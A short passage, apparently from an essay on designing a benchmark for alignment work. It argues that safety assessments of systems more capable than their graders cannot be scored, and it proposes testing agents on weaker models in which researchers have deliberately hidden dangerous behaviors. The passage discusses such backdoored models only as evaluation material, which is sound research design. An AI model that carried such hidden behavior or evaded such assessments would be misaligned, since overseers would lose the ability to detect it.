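Some alignment work would have no row. The nonprofit could not include an overall safety assessment of a system more capable than its graders, because nobody would know the right answer. It could test agents on assessing weaker models in which researchers had deliberately hidden a dangerous behavior, but it should list the harder assessment as untested. It should also list choosing which alignment problems to work on as untested, unless some of its tasks leave that choice to the agent.
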